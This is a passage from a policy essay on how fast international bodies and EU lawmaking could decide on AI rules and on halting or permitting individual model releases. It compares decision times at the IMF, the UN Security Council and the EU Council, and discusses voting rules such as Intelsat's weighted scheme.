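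The pace of model releases matters less for decisions on compute than for decisions on rules, because a cluster that opens a year late can still train whatever model is current by then. Its owners do lose a year of use.

### Halting or permitting one model's release

A decision to halt a closed model can come too late if people can already download a similar one. Suppose a closed model is unusually good at hacking. If the present gap between closed and downloadable models persists, people will be able to download a model with similar skills about half a year after the closed model's release. An early halt would give companies and governments that half year to repair vulnerable software. A decision that took 231 days, as the Omnibus did, would come after the half year had ended.

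Most users may also have switched to newer models by then. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on Vercel, a company that provides tools for web developers, have a half-life of about six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers probably switch faster than hospitals or ministries do, so these figures can't represent all users.

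The body would have more time if it could examine models before release. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score with private models before they release a model that reaches it. Open-weight developers may do the same, but the body could at least finish its tests before the public has access.

Decisions by standing boards and councils are a better comparison here than the average time for a law, because a body that applies existing rules to one AI model doesn't have to negotiate a general text. The IMF approved South Korea's loan one day after the formal request, the UN Security Council met on Libya within six days, and the EU's Council took 16 days to decide on gas savings. A body ruling on a single model could probably vote within days or weeks if its members wanted to.

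However, these are some of the fastest cases on record, and the Korean figure leaves out the talks before the request. For an AI model, the equivalent of those talks is testing. If members received the test results only two or three days before the vote, as IMF directors did with staff assessments of very large loans, they would have little choice but to trust the staff.

The effects of a veto or a delay also depend on whether developers may release a model while the body is still deciding. Suppose that five governments must agree unanimously and one disagrees with the rest. That government can make sure the release goes ahead if developers may release a model until the body halts it, but can keep the model off the market if they must wait for a permit. Similarly, a slow body lets risky models through if it has to act to halt them, and holds up safe ones if developers need its permission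 first.

We can't learn much about this choice from the studies of EU laws. A pending law normally leaves the existing rules in place, whatever those are. The Omnibus, with its fixed deadline, was an exception.

### Which findings carry over

An AI body would probably also decide more slowly when its members want different things. Laws and trade talks both tend to take longer when governments' preferences differ, though the pattern is clearer on some measures than others. Forethought's overview gives the example of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that needs unanimity but can set policy quickly because its members mostly agree.

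Decisions about one company's model could divide governments more than general rules do. The developer's home country stands to gain most from the release, while the risks may spread everywhere. In the Security Council, civil wars on a permanent member's border were 80 percent less likely to reach the agenda at any given time. A powerful government might similarly protect its own AI company by keeping the case off an international body's agenda. The body's recorded decision times could then look short because they would leave out the hardest cases.

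Requiring more actors to agree should also slow decisions, but the estimates for the European Parliament are a poor guide to by how much. Part of Parliament's effect comes from committees, amendments and second readings, which a board deciding on a single AI model wouldn't need. The trade studies, which found that talks with more parties were slower, are somewhat more relevant because they concern only governments, though those governments were negotiating whole treaties.

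The finding on urgency partly applies to AI. The EU's fastest crisis measures were narrow or temporary, and halting one model for a few weeks would be both. But in those crises, governments could already see the gas shortage or the pandemic. A worrying test result may not create the same pressure if no one has been harmed yet. Governments may also agree that a problem is urgent and still argue for years about the solution, as they did over the EU's asylum reform.

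The effect of the voting rule is the hardest finding to apply to AI. Estimates for EU laws disagree widely, so none of them can be taken as the time that majority voting would save an AI body. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to about 50 organizations, who rated organizations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. The survey supports majority voting, but it measured opinions rather than speed.

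A new AI body would also lack the long-established routines of the EU's ambassadors and the IMF's board. Its first decisions could easily be slower than those of the institutions that researchers have studied, even if it had the same number of members and the same voting rule.

### Are intergovernmental bodies too slow?

Forethought's overview lists slowness among the weaknesses of the IAEA as a model for governing AI. It cites the length of the agency's projects and the fact that the agency, founded in 1957, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968. Forethought describes the overview as a rough note, written in about 20 hours and based largely on conversations with language models, so these judgments need better support.

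The eleven years measure how long governments took to give the agency a leading role, not how long its board takes to decide. An AI body could likewise wait years for its powers and then decide quickly. For anyone worried about frontier AI, the wait would be the bigger problem.

A voting rule that makes later decisions faster can make that first stage harder. According to Forethought, states join more readily and comply better under unanimity, but decisions are slow. Majority voting is quicker but puts off states that expect to lose votes. Weighted votes attract powerful states at the expense of weaker ones. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, doesn't weight its members' votes, and the United States never joined.

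Intelsat, which ran a global satellite network, found a compromise. Under its first agreements, from 1964 to 1973, votes depended on telephone traffic, and the United States always held more than half. When members couldn't agree unanimously, 14 kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win some European support. For budgets, contracts and satellite launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, which the United States could get without European votes.

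Bargaining theory implies that the rule limited what the Europeans could demand. If a 60-day delay reduced the value of a contract to the United States by 5 percent, the United States had no reason to make concessions worth more than that. The same kind of rule could stop a minority from blocking an AI project indefinitely, but it would not stop the largest member from vetoing one. Also, new models now come out less than 60 days apart on average. A shorter period would fit the pace of AI better but give smaller members less protection.

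Slow lawmaking is less of a problem for rules that don't depend on the details of a model. The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies whether a simple program or GPT-6.2 does the scoring. But this argument has limits, since negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models while the Act was pending. A legislature can reduce the risk of a law falling behind new models by writing the lasting principles into law and letting a standing body decide on individual models. That would move the urgent decisions out of the 639-day process, but creating the body would first take that long or longer.

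Saravakos (2026) objects to making speed the goal at all. *Speed Over Substance*, his briefing for a network of market-oriented think tanks, criticizes the Commission's reform plans of April 2026, arguing that faster procedures could weaken consultation and the assessment of a law's effects, and allow weaker protection for consumers, workers and the environment. Impact assessments already often leave out the effects on small companies and particular regions, and sentences in EU laws are nearly twice as long as plain-English standards recommend.

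These flaws show that EU laws need improvement, but not that fast laws are worse than slow ones. EU lawmaking takes 21 months on average and has still produced them, so long negotiations evidently don't guarantee a good text. The World Bank studies are more direct evidence that haste does harm, because they found that projects with longer preparation tended to get better ratings.

Saravakos makes a stronger point about implementation. He puts the rate at which member states write EU rules into national law below 50 percent, and argues that faster work in Brussels won't remove this bottleneck. Similarly, passing the AI Act a year earlier wouldn't have helped much unless its technical standards had also been ready earlier.

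The harm from a hasty mistake also differs between the three decisions. A bad law can stay in force for years, and a compute cluster built in the wrong place is hard to move. Halting a closed model by mistake sets its developer and users back some weeks, provided that the halt expires unless the body renews it. A mistaken release of a model's weights is permanent.
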